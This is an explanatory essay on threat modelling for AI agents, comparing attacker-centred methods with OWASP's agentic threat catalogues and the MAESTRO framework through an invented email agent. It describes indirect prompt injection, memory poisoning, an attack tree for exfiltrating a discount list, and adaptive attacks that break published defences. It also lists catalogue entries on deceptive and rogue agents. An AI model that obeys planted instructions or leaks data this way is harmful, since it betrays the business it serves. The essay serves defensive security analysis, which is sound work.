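# Threat modelling for AI agents from the attacker's side, compared with component-centred taxonomies

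## What a threat model is and where it can start

In threat modelling, a computer security practice, engineers or reviewers examine a system, ideally while it is still a design, and write down what could go wrong, who or what could cause it, and what they will do about it. The written account is the threat model. Shostack observed in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, after a decade of the practice there, that people use the phrase loosely. "Threat" can mean the attacker or the thing that might happen, and "threat model" can mean a set of security requirements or an analysis of a design. Here a threat is something that might happen, and the person behind it, if there is one, is an attacker or adversary.

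### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. Anthropic lists the parts of an agent as the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber agencies in five countries, adds memory and external data sources.

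A small invented agent will make the definitions easier to follow. A furniture wholesaler uses it to handle customer mail, and it consists of:

- a model, which the wholesaler rents from an AI developer;
- instructions, in which the wholesaler tells the model to answer routine questions, book deliveries and keep the customer discount list private;
- tools for reading the inbox, searching the company's shared drive and sending mail;
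- a memory file, where the agent keeps notes from one day to the next;
- retrieved documents, meaning whatever mails, attachments and files the tools bring in.

At each step, the surrounding software joins the wholesaler's instructions, the notes and the latest mail into a single sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and the model computes what should come next. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that every token passes through the same attention mechanism, the calculation that relates each token to the others, and that nothing built into this mechanism separates instructions from data.

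Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers largely solved it with parameterised queries, which keep the command apart from the user's input so that the database never treats the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this fix does not work for language models because they have no separate slot for input. Developers can put markers around outside text or train the model to give their own instructions priority. These measures help, but delimiters and role labels "do not create a hard security boundary", according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). Researchers are still working on a firmer separation. LLMON, for example, trains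 models on text in labelled blocks, where an instruction takes effect only if an explicit call refers to it.

Prompt injection exploits this shared channel with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who, without accessing the recruiter's system, hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. The attack does not work every time because, as Willison (2025) notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, models do not respond identically on each run. The wholesaler's agent has all three elements of Willison's "trifecta", which are private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out.

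### Threats, vulnerabilities and assets

The standard definitions predate AI agents. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on a system's resources. A vulnerability is a characteristic of the system that makes a threat possible, and an attack is something a malicious intruder does to exploit a vulnerability. For the wholesaler, the threat might be that the discount list leaves the company. A mail tool that sends to any address is a vulnerability, and an email from a competitor containing hidden instructions is an attack.

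The words "or otherwise" matter for agents because the same threat can come true without an attack, for example if the model attaches the discount list to the wrong reply by mistake. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US standards agency NIST lists the behaviour of uncompromised models as a security risk, alongside adversarial attacks and planted backdoors.

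SEBoK's *System Security*, an entry in a systems engineering reference work, defines an asset as an item of value to a stakeholder. Security people usually describe harm to assets as the loss of one of three properties, which Hernan, Lambert and colleagues define roughly as follows in *Threat Modeling*. Confidentiality means that only the intended people can get at the data. Integrity means that only appropriate people change data and resources, and only in appropriate ways. Availability means that the system is ready when people need it and performs acceptably. Confidentiality is lost if the discount list goes to a competitor, integrity if a false delivery date gets into the memory file, and availability if the agent is too overloaded to answer customers.

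A trust boundary is a point where data or authority passes between parts trusted to different degrees. Hernan and colleagues call it perhaps the most subjective element of a model, because trust depends on the purpose. One might trust a mechanic with a car but not with a bank account. In the wholesaler's agent, a stranger's mail crosses a trust boundary when the inbox tool loads it into the prompt. Conventional software can keep treating the mail as untrusted after it crosses. In the agent, the prompt may label the text as external, but nothing forces the model to act on the label.

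### Three places to start

A reviewer of the wholesaler's agent must first choose where to start. Shostack distinguished attacker-centric, software-centric and asset-centric threat modelling, and found strengths and weaknesses in each. These approaches differ most visibly in the question the reviewer asks first.

In attacker-centred analysis, the reviewer asks who would want something from the company and how they could get it. A competitor might want the discount list, for example. The reviewer then works backwards from that goal to the ways of reaching it, some of which may not involve the agent.

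Architecture-centred analysis starts with what the system consists of and where data moves. The reviewer draws the inbox, the model, the memory file, the drive and the connections between them, then asks what can go wrong at each. Component-centred taxonomies supply ready-made answers. Those for agents include the layered MAESTRO framework and the catalogues from OWASP, a software security foundation.

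Asset-led analysis starts with what the company most wants to protect. The discount list is one obvious answer. The company's reputation is another, since the agent sends mail on its behalf, but it is easy to miss on a diagram because no box contains it.

Reviewers can reach the same threat by any of these routes, and they often combine them. The starting point determines what they look at first and what they have to remember to add.

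### STRIDE: asking what can go wrong at each part

The best-known architecture-centred method is STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg introduced in April 1999 for all Microsoft product teams to use during design. According to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*, their paper appeared in an internal company journal and was not public for over a decade. STRIDE stands for six categories of threat, and Hernan and colleagues pair each with the security property that guards against it. The examples here apply the categories to the wholesaler's agent.

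| Threat | Property that guards against it | Example in the invented agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger writes to the agent under the owner's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone plants a false note in the memory file |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee denies having told the agent to grant a discount, and no log settles the matter |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The agent mails the discount list to an outsider |
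| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of long mails keeps the agent from serving customers |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A stranger's mail causes a search of the shared drive, which the stranger has no right to open |

STRIDE is a checklist that becomes a method when a reviewer applies it to a data flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, data stores, outside parties and the data moving between them, with dotted lines for trust boundaries. Microsoft called this technique "STRIDE per element". The reviewer considers tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for data flows and data stores, all six categories for processes (running code), and spoofing and repudiation for the people and outside systems at the edges. Shostack adds repudiation for stores that hold logs, since an attacker may want to delete the record.

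On the wholesaler's diagram, the flow of incoming mail gets three questions, the memory file three, the software that runs the model six, and each customer two. The method is deliberately slow because Microsoft wanted engineers with only modest security expertise to get repeatable results, which brainstorming did not give them. Shostack reports that a typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements.

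Indirect prompt injection can fit more than one STRIDE category. Nobody altered the competitor's mail on its way to the inbox, so "tampering with a data flow" does not really fit. A reviewer is more likely to record the problem as elevation of privilege at the model, or as spoofing because the text poses as an instruction from the owner. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges that the scheme is not a rigorous classification and that its categories overlap a great deal. Hernan and colleagues advise, "Don't get too hung up over the terminology," and the overlap matters little if the reviewer writes the threat down somewhere.

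They acknowledge a more serious limit, which is that going through the components one by one cannot prove the whole system secure, because threats often appear only when someone joins components together and breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. The table of threats per element reflected the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issued updates, and Shostack expected other organisations to extend or replace it.

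STRIDE and tree diagrams have also been used together from early on. Hernan and colleagues work through the example of a database that collects figures from a sales force. After a first pass through the data flows and stores, they turned to prebuilt "threat trees", whose lowest branches serve as leading questions. One of these questions led them to an attack they had missed, in which a salesperson could submit the same valid figures twice and win a trip to Hawaii.

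### Attack trees: working back from a goal

An attack tree starts instead with the attacker's goal, which is the root. Below it are the ways to achieve that goal, then the ways to achieve each of those, down to the leaves, which are steps that need no further splitting. The attacker needs only one branch under an OR node but every branch under an AND node. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) brought the idea to a wide readership, though Schneier had filed for a patent on it in December 1996 and engineers at Bell Laboratories had drawn similar trees before that.

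In Schneier's example, an attacker who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or have installed it badly beforehand. Learning the combination by eavesdropping is an AND node because someone has to listen in and the owner has to say the combination aloud.

The analyst then gives each leaf a value. It can be as simple as "possible" or "impossible", or it can be a price, and two rules carry prices up the tree:

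- the cost of an OR node is the cost of its cheapest branch;
- the cost of an AND node is the sum of its branches.

Here is a small tree for the wholesaler. The tree and its prices are invented, and the attacker is a competitor with no existing connection to the company.

**Goal: obtain the discount list (OR) = $450**

- Make the agent mail it out (AND) = $450
  - Put text in front of the model (OR) = $10
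    - Send a mail to the inbox: $10
    - Plant the text in a supplier's catalogue that the company saves to its drive: $150
  - Word the text so that the model follows it: $400
  - Receive the list at an untraceable mailbox: $40
- Log in as an employee (AND) = $1,500
  - Obtain a password: $600
  - Get past the second login check: $900
- Bribe an employee: $5,000

Using the agent costs $10 + $400 + $40 = $450, and logging in costs $600 + $900 = $1,500. The root's cost is the lowest of $450, $1,500 and $5,000, so the attack to worry about is the one that uses the agent.

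Suppose the wholesaler stops the agent from reading mail from strangers. The attacker can replace that $10 leaf with the supplier's catalogue at $150. This raises the cost of the agent branch by $140 to $590, but it is still the cheapest way in. Suppose instead that the wholesaler leaves the inbox alone and lets the agent send mail only to registered customers. This blocks the last leaf of the agent branch, which has no substitute. An AND node is impossible if any of its branches is impossible, so the cheapest remaining attack costs $1,500 and doesn't involve the agent. Each measure blocks one leaf, and their effects differ only because of where those leaves sit in the tree.

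Schneier called these "what if" games. In the safe example, the cheapest attack without special equipment was to bribe the person who knew the combination, for $20,000. Paying that person better would raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to make threats.

The results of the arithmetic can be no more accurate than the guesses at the leaves. The arithmetic also ignores the chance that a step fails, unless the analyst gives the leaves probabilities too, or risk scores, as the MATRA method does for agents. The tree contains only the attacks that somebody thought of, so Schneier suggested giving it to a colleague to add more, and repeating this over months if necessary.

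### What an adversary model adds

Every price in the wholesaler's attack tree depends on who the attacker is. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a passage on attack trees from a book about server security, notes that its own figures assume an attacker who hires others for each task. It adds that estimates of time might be more useful for a skilled intruder working alone.

An adversary model is an explicit set of assumptions about an attacker's goal, access, knowledge, skill and persistence. In *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology*, Salter, Saydjari and colleagues (1998) described adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance for risk, and compared those traits with the system's vulnerabilities to see whether a real threat existed. In their view, defenders need countermeasures only for attacks that fit an adversary's resources and objectives.

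A list of threats might instead contain the entry "indirect prompt injection leads to disclosure of the discount list", which is true of the wholesaler's agent whoever the potential attackers are. The entry doesn't specify who could carry out the attack, what they would need first, or whether they would bother. If the agent sends mail only to registered customers, the agent branch is closed to the competitor but open to an attacker who is already a registered customer. The attack would cost that customer less than before: $10 for the mail, $400 for the wording and nothing for the mailbox, $410 in all. The list of threats is the same for both attackers. A customer who fears being caught might still hold back, because the stolen discount list would go to an address in the wholesaler's own records. This is why Salter and colleagues include risk tolerance in the description of an attacker.

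*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, several American universities and other companies, describes its adversary in two sentences. The adversary controls or influences webpages, documents, code repositories or tool outputs that the agent encounters, and wants the agent to misuse its resources, for instance by sending out sensitive files. The adversary doesn't need access to the model's internals or to have already compromised the trusted components that enforce the security policy. The paper also treats the model itself as untrusted, a potential attacker that the wholesaler's tree leaves out. The enforcing components must therefore withstand hostile requests from the model too, whether or not an outsider prompted them.

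## Why reviewers ask for explicit adversary models

Researchers who test defences make the clearest calls for explicit adversary models. Government agencies and the organisations that answer their consultations have mostly asked about threats and controls in general terms.

### What agencies and respondents asked for

In January 2026 NIST invited comments on the security of AI agents. It asked what methods developers could use to anticipate, identify and assess threats. It also noted that not every threat applies to every agent, and asked how someone could assess a particular agent. An adversary model would be a reasonable answer to both questions, because it helps a reviewer decide which threats matter in a given deployment. But the terms "threat model", "adversary model" and "attack tree" do not appear in the notice.

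Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarise more than 80 substantive comments in NIST's overview, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*. Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. They also widely agreed that established cybersecurity practices remain relevant but need adapting.

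In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a separate round-up for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) found that the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. Most of their ten takeaways concern controls, such as giving agents their own identities, restricting their permissions and enforcing rules outside the model. The ten include neither adversary models nor attack trees, although a digest of that many filings could easily leave out a request that only one or two made.

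One filing, the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did recommend structured threat modelling while developers are still designing an agent. The foundation maintains standards for logging in and granting access online, and a threat-modelling subgroup wrote the filing. The subgroup called agent-specific threat frameworks immature. Its main evidence was that SAFE-MCP, a catalogue of attacks on a protocol that connects agents to tools, documented six ways of getting at credentials, whereas the subgroup had collected more than twenty. That gap matters to anyone who relies on the catalogue, but the furniture wholesaler can't learn from either list which methods a competitor could actually use.

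When NIST asked how to assess a particular agent, the OpenID Foundation recommended looking at how the agent identifies itself. An agent that uses a person's credentials, or holds a key that never expires, poses different risks from one with short-lived credentials limited to the task. This advice is sensible, but it describes the system and omits the attacker.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore held a similar consultation in late 2025, on draft guidance for securing agents. In its *Request for Comment Response* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike recommended that organisations update their threat models with current intelligence about attackers' behaviour, including prompt injection campaigns and attackers who use agents themselves. It also wanted threat models to cover "orchestration planes", the software that passes requests between people, agents and tools. CrowdStrike therefore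 asked for both attacker-centred and architecture-centred analysis.

The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore raised more practical concerns in its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation Feedback* (2025). It asked how to follow untrusted data through a system without expensive new tools, and how much human oversight is adequate. It also suggested regular penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in. Neither of these two responses mentions attack trees.

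No named reviewer seems to have asked for attack trees for AI agents, so the case for them has to rest on what they can do. The case for adversary models is better documented, because researchers have shown how tests go wrong without them.

### Success rates depend on the attacker

Researchers usually measure a defence against prompt injection by its attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Suppose a vendor tells the wholesaler that only 1% of malicious mails get past its filter. If the competitor sends one mail, the wholesaler faces little risk. If the competitor sends 100, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 mails, it is above 99%.

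Real attempts are not independent. A filter that catches one wording will probably catch a near copy, which helps the wholesaler. But a competitor who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 100 mails. The wholesaler can't interpret the vendor's figure without knowing how many attempts the test attacker made and whether the attacker could learn from earlier ones.

The attacker's access to the model matters too. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, define three levels:

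- A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would alter the output.
- A black-box attacker with scores can send the model any input and see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, but can't look inside.
- A generation-only attacker can also send any input, but sees only the finished text.

A stranger who writes to the wholesaler has less access than any of these, because the stranger sees only the emails the agent sends. A defence might therefore hold against the stranger even if it fails against a white-box attacker. If it holds in tests against a generation-only attacker who tried hard enough, that is some evidence that it would also hold against the stranger.

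Nasr and colleagues also distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden, from prompt injections, in which the attacker is someone else. The wholesaler would therefore learn little about the danger of strangers' mail from a jailbreak success rate.

Published results are hard to compare for the same reasons. Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassed eight defences with success rates consistently over 50%. Nasr and colleagues achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences they tested. The two teams used different attacks on different sets of defences, so the lower figure doesn't show that the eight defences are stronger. Nasr and colleagues also warn against ranking the defences within their own study, because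 they tested each one in roughly the way its designers had.

### Weak test attackers make defences look strong

Designers have typically tested their defences against a fixed collection of known malicious prompts, or against general-purpose attack programs run with little computing power. A real attacker who knows about a defence can adapt the attack to it. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, adapted their attacks to each of 12 recent defences.

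Their attacks share a common loop. The attacker produces candidate texts, observes how the defended model responds, keeps the more promising candidates and uses them to produce the next batch. The team ran this loop with four kinds of attacker:

- a program that uses gradients to work out which changes to the text would help;
- a language model that learns to write better attacks through reinforcement learning, in which it receives a reward according to how well each attempt does;
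- a search program that keeps a pool of candidates and has a language model vary the best ones;
- people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest.

For each defence, the team chose an attack it expected to work well and checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks had not merely exploited a flaw in the scoring. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. The designers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

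Results for two of the simpler defences varied widely with the attacker. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model keeps following it. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time. The search program succeeded more than 95% of the time against the same defences, and the contestants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

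Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it would take. As is conventional in cryptography, they assumed that the attacker knows how the system works. In their view, a defence that fails against any attack of this kind cannot count as robust.

That seems right as a standard for a general claim of robustness. It is less informative for the wholesaler, whose competitor may not have a cluster of processors or 500 contestants to look for attacks. In the wholesaler's attack tree, it costs $400 to word the text so that the model follows it. A defence that a well-equipped laboratory can break might still raise that price beyond what the competitor would pay. The study doesn't show whether it would, because the team did not set out to measure the cost of each attack. But an analyst who had based the price of that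 leaf on the 1% result would have badly overrated the defence.

NIST also concluded, after its own experiments with agent hijacking, that evaluations need to be adaptive. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in their responses to NIST's request, cited adaptive attacks with success rates above 90%. They add that respondents explicitly rejected model refusals as a security control.

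### What published adversary models contain

There are two common ways to write an adversary model down. One is to describe a few typical attackers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", do this with five classes. The other is to define several scales and place each attacker on all of them. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, uses four:

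- **Position** is where the attacker stands. An external attacker has no access to the system but can put content where the agent will find it. A semi-trusted one has legitimate but limited access, as a malicious user does. A supply-chain attacker can compromise the models, tools or frameworks from which someone built the agent.
- **Knowledge** runs from black-box, where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, through gray-box, where they know the architecture but not the model's weights, to white-box, where they have full access.
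- **Goal** is to break confidentiality, integrity or availability.
- **Persistence** is either a single interaction or a campaign over many sessions.

These options give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations, though some are unlikely in practice. The table matches the five classes with Chu's positions. The matches and examples are illustrative.

| Class in Dehghantanha and Homayoun | What the attacker controls | Example at the wholesaler | Closest position in Chu |
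|---|---|---|---|
| External attacker | Prompts or links sent through public channels | A stranger who writes to the inbox | External |
| Malicious content provider | Material that the agent may read | A supplier who hides text in a catalogue | External |
| Supply-chain attacker | A plugin, package or model that the agent depends on | The author of a doctored mail tool | Supply-chain |
| Insider or developer | Instructions, settings, secrets or documents | An employee who rewrites the agent's instructions | Semi-trusted, but with more access than Chu's example |
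| Compromised service | An outside service that the agent trusts | Someone who has taken over the company's file storage | Supply-chain, roughly |

Chu observes that most earlier surveys described adversaries only by their goals. That criticism does not fit Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who classify attackers mainly by position and list seven attack goals separately, including data theft, fraud and running up the victim's bills. But they have no scale for attackers' knowledge, so the same "external attacker" could know nothing about the wholesaler's software or have helped write it.

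Some attackers are easier to describe in one scheme than in the other. The stranger who mails the wholesaler's agent partly fits two of the five classes. Like the external attacker, the stranger sends messages through a public channel, but the agent reads them as material to process, as it would a content provider's webpage. On Chu's scale the stranger is simply external. The rogue employee is easy to assign to a class but hard to place on Chu's scale, because someone who can rewrite the agent's instructions has more than limited access. Chu deals with this in a separate list of six actors whom a defender might wrongly trust. The list includes the agent's developer and operator, as well as other agents, which have no class of their own among the five.

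Chu's persistence scale needs some care because an attack's effect can persist after the attacker has stopped trying. Chu describes attacks in which text enters an agent's long-term memory in one session and does its damage in a later one, so neither session contains evidence of both events. A stranger could plant that text with a single email. A reviewer should therefore record separately how long the attacker keeps trying and how long the planted text can survive.

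Neither scheme includes the attacker's money, time or tolerance for risk, although Salter and colleagues included resources and risk tolerance in their description of adversaries in 1998. The omission matters most to someone building an attack tree with prices, who needs to know an attacker's budget to tell which branches the attacker would choose. Nasr and colleagues do state their assumption that the attacker has a lot of computing resources.

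The newer work also differs on whether the model itself is an adversary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats it as one, whereas Chu's six actors are all outside the agent's own model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun fall between these two positions. They want the surrounding software to check the model's output before acting on it, but they count the model's weights among the components a defender must be able to trust.

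NIST is revising its vocabulary for attacks. Its November 2026 draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, and by when in a system's life they happen. NIST (2026) announced that this edition focuses on attacks on agents and has a new index for them, and it is taking comments until 18 December. A shared vocabulary would make adversary models easier to compare, though someone still has to write one for each system.

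### A complete model for a stranger with an email account

The following model describes a stranger who can reach the wholesaler's agent only by email. The agent and the details are invented. The model combines Chu's four scales with the resources and risk tolerance that Salter and colleagues considered.

| Attribute | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get the customer discount list to a mailbox outside the company |
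| Access | Can send any number of mails and attachments to the public inbox, and can read the agent's replies. Has no login, no contact with staff or suppliers, and no way to change the agent's tools |
| Knowledge | Knows which model the wholesaler rents and which tools the agent has, but has not seen its instructions or memory file |
| Skill and resources | Can adapt published attack techniques, and has $1,000 to spend |
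| Persistence | Will keep trying for a month. Text that gets into the memory file may stay there longer |
| Tolerance for risk | Will not use a name or mailbox that could lead back to them |

In Chu's terms, this attacker is external, gray-box and persistent, and aims to breach confidentiality. The assumption about knowledge matters because a stranger who knows which model the wholesaler rents can rent it too, build an imitation of the agent and practise on that. The failed attempts would not appear in the wholesaler's logs. Limiting the number of mails from each sender would therefore restrict the stranger much less than it seems to.

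The reviewer can now go through a catalogue of threats and ask which ones this stranger could carry out. Dehghantanha and Homayoun help here by listing what an attacker typically needs for each route:

- **Malicious text in a prompt** requires some content that the agent will read. The stranger can supply this by sending a mail.
- **Poisoned documents** require a way to change the collection that the agent searches. The stranger has none, unless the agent or an employee saves attachments to the shared drive.
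- **Poisoned memory** requires a memory that the attacker can write to. The stranger can't open the file, but the agent writes its own notes about the mail it receives, so a mail may be enough.
- **A compromised component** requires the company to trust a plugin or package that the attacker controls. This is out of the stranger's reach.

The exercise removes one entry and turns another into a question that the wholesaler can answer, namely what happens to attachments.

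The adversary model also changes what the earlier attack tree implies. The stranger can afford the $450 attack through the agent, but not the $1,500 needed to log in as an employee or the $5,000 bribe. Stopping the agent from reading strangers' mail only raised the competitor's costs, but it closes the agent branch completely to this stranger, who has no contact with suppliers and so can't fall back on a catalogue. This defence requires a mail system that can detect forged sender addresses. Letting the agent send mail only to registered customers would also stop the stranger, since the cheapest remaining attack costs more than the stranger has.

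Both measures make it harder for new customers to write in and get an answer, which the wholesaler presumably wants them to be able to do. Both also work only as long as the stranger has no customer account. If opening an account takes two minutes and nobody checks the applicant's name, the wholesaler shouldn't assume that a competitor won't open one. The stranger could then write from an accepted address and receive the list at a registered one without revealing who they are. A reviewer who disagrees with the wholesaler's conclusions can point to that line of the table and change it.

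The table can also serve as a test specification. The testers would get a month, $1,000 and an email account, and could practise on their own copy of the agent. They would succeed if the discount list arrived in an outside mailbox. If two vendors tested their filters on the same agent under these conditions, with testers of similar skill, the wholesaler could reasonably compare the results.

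## Component-centred threat catalogues for agents

A reviewer who has described the attacker still needs a list of threats to check that description against. One candidate is OWASP's *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations*. The current version (1.1, December 2025) lists 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17.

### Seventeen threats and six questions

OWASP begins with a reference architecture, a diagram of the parts an agent usually has. The application containing the agent's code accepts text, and sometimes files, images or sound, and passes them to one or more language models. The agent reaches tools and outside services through the framework its developers used, or through function calls that the model writes. The architecture also includes a store for long-term memory and other data sources, such as a vector database, which finds passages by similarity of meaning. The multi-agent version adds messages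 between agents and, in some systems, an agent that coordinates the others.

The furniture wholesaler's agent fits the single-agent drawing. The reviewer then identifies the threats by answering six questions about the system. The table below paraphrases the questions and gives the wholesaler's answers in the last column.

| Question | Threats to consider if the answer is yes | The wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
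| Does the agent work out its own steps towards a goal? | T6 goal manipulation, T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviour, T8 untraceable actions | Yes |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 memory poisoning, T5 cascading hallucinations | Yes |
| Does it act through tools, commands or integrations? | T2 tool misuse, T3 privilege compromise, T4 resource overload, T11 unexpected code execution, T16 abuse of agent protocols, T17 supply chain compromise | Yes |
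| Does the system rely on authentication? | T9 identity spoofing | Yes |
| Does it need people in order to work? | T10 overwhelming the human reviewer, T15 manipulation of people | Partly: nobody approves its mails, but customers act on them |
| Does it consist of several agents? | T12 poisoned communication, T13 rogue agents, T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems | No |

The questions rule out only the three multi-agent threats, so the wholesaler may have 14 left. Some of those barely apply. For example, T11 comes up because the agent uses tools, even though it can't run code. The reviewer has to remove such entries by hand.

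For each threat, OWASP gives a description, attack scenarios and countermeasures. Six "playbooks", roughly one per question, sort the countermeasures into prevention, response and monitoring. The playbook for tools, for instance, recommends running tools in an isolated environment, granting access only when a task requires it, and logging every call.

The list covers only threats that agents create or change. OWASP refers readers to its other lists for the rest, including most weaknesses in document retrieval. The scope has since widened to include supply chain attacks as T17, although the text still includes an explanation of why they need no new entry.

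An entry can also be unclear about whether the threat requires an attacker. The summary table describes T7 as misbehaviour that arises without direct malicious input, but in the longer description, attackers cause it through prompt injection. A reviewer working from an adversary model would want to know which is meant, because only the second depends on what the attacker can do.

OWASP follows no particular threat-modelling method, arguing that a method can discourage newcomers. It recommends that practitioners choose one that suits their organisation.

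### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP released a shorter list, the Top 10, in the same month. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), describes version 1.1 of the longer list as a minor update to align it with the Top 10. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) calls the Top 10 a "compass" for the main risks, built on the project's earlier work and mapped to the longer list. The matches in this table are approximate and based on the names and definitions.

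| Top 10 entry | What happens | Closest threats in the longer list |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | T6 |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | T2 |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have | T3, T9 |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The agent loads a malicious tool, model or prompt | T17 |
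| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | T11 |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False content in memory or retrieved documents steers later behaviour | T1 |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | T12, T16 |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault or attack spreads through linked agents | T5, in part |
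| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | T15 |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | T7, T13 |

Resource overload, missing logs and exhausted human reviewers have no entry of their own in the Top 10. A team can start with the Top 10, but it should check all 17 threats before deciding that it has finished.

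### MAESTRO's seven layers

In February 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), which instead sorts threats by the layers of technology on which an agent depends. The framework is called MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome). Huang was also a core contributor to OWASP's list, so agreement between the two catalogues is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate teams would be.

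| Layer | What belongs there | Threats listed | In the wholesaler's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Agent ecosystem | Business applications and marketplaces where agents meet users | 13 | The mail service that customers use |
| 6 Security and compliance | Controls that cut across the other layers | 7 | Access rules |
| 5 Evaluation and observability | Testing, monitoring and logs | 6 | The record of the agent's actions |
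| 4 Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, cloud services and containers (packaged software) | 6 | The server that runs the agent |
| 3 Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | 6 | The software that assembles prompts and calls tools |
| 2 Data operations | Databases, vector stores and retrieval | 6 | The memory file and shared drive |
| 1 Foundation models | The underlying model | 6 | The rented model |

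That makes 50 entries, many of them outside OWASP's list. Layer 5, for example, includes attackers feeding false data to the monitoring system and sensitive information leaking through the logs. The wholesaler could easily overlook the logs, which may contain the discount list even if the agent never mails it.

Other entries will be of little use to the wholesaler. Several in Layer 7, such as false reviews and manipulated prices, concern marketplaces for agents. All seven threats in Layer 6 concern AI agents that work as security tools, which the wholesaler doesn't have.

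None of the 50 entries is called prompt injection. A reviewer would have to recognise it as adversarial examples in Layer 1, input validation attacks in Layer 3 or goal manipulation in Layer 7. The term appears only later, in one of eight short descriptions of common agent designs, where Huang associates it with conversational agents that accept a wide range of input.

Huang adds five threats that cross layers:

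- **Supply chain attacks** use a compromised component in one layer, such as a software library, to affect another.
- **Lateral movement** takes an attacker from one layer, such as the server, into others.
- **Privilege escalation** means gaining unauthorised rights in one layer and using them elsewhere.
- **Data leakage** exposes one layer's sensitive data through another.
- **Goal misalignment cascades** spread one agent's distorted goal to the agents it deals with.

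To apply MAESTRO, a team goes through six steps:

1. Divide the system into the seven layers and define the agent's capabilities, goals and interactions.
2. Go through the threats for each layer and adapt them to the system.
3. Examine how a weakness in one layer could affect the others.
4. Score the likelihood and impact of each threat, and rank the results.
5. Plan countermeasures for the threats that matter most.
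6. Put them in place, keep monitoring, and update the model as the system changes.

Scoring a threat's likelihood requires some idea of who the attacker is, but the steps do not include describing the attacker. The stranger with an email account and $1,000 is unlikely to tamper with the wholesaler's server software, but a dishonest employee of the hosting company could do it much more easily. Two reviewers who assume different attackers could therefore give the same threat very different scores, and readers of the finished model would not be able to tell why.

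Huang designed MAESTRO to fill gaps in older methods, including STRIDE. STRIDE is, in Huang's view, a good starting point but too narrow to cover attacks on machine learning, such as data poisoning. Huang also argues that it represents an agent's autonomous behaviour poorly and does not explicitly cover interactions between agents. OWASP likewise thinks STRIDE needs extending for AI, and regards MAESTRO as such an extension.

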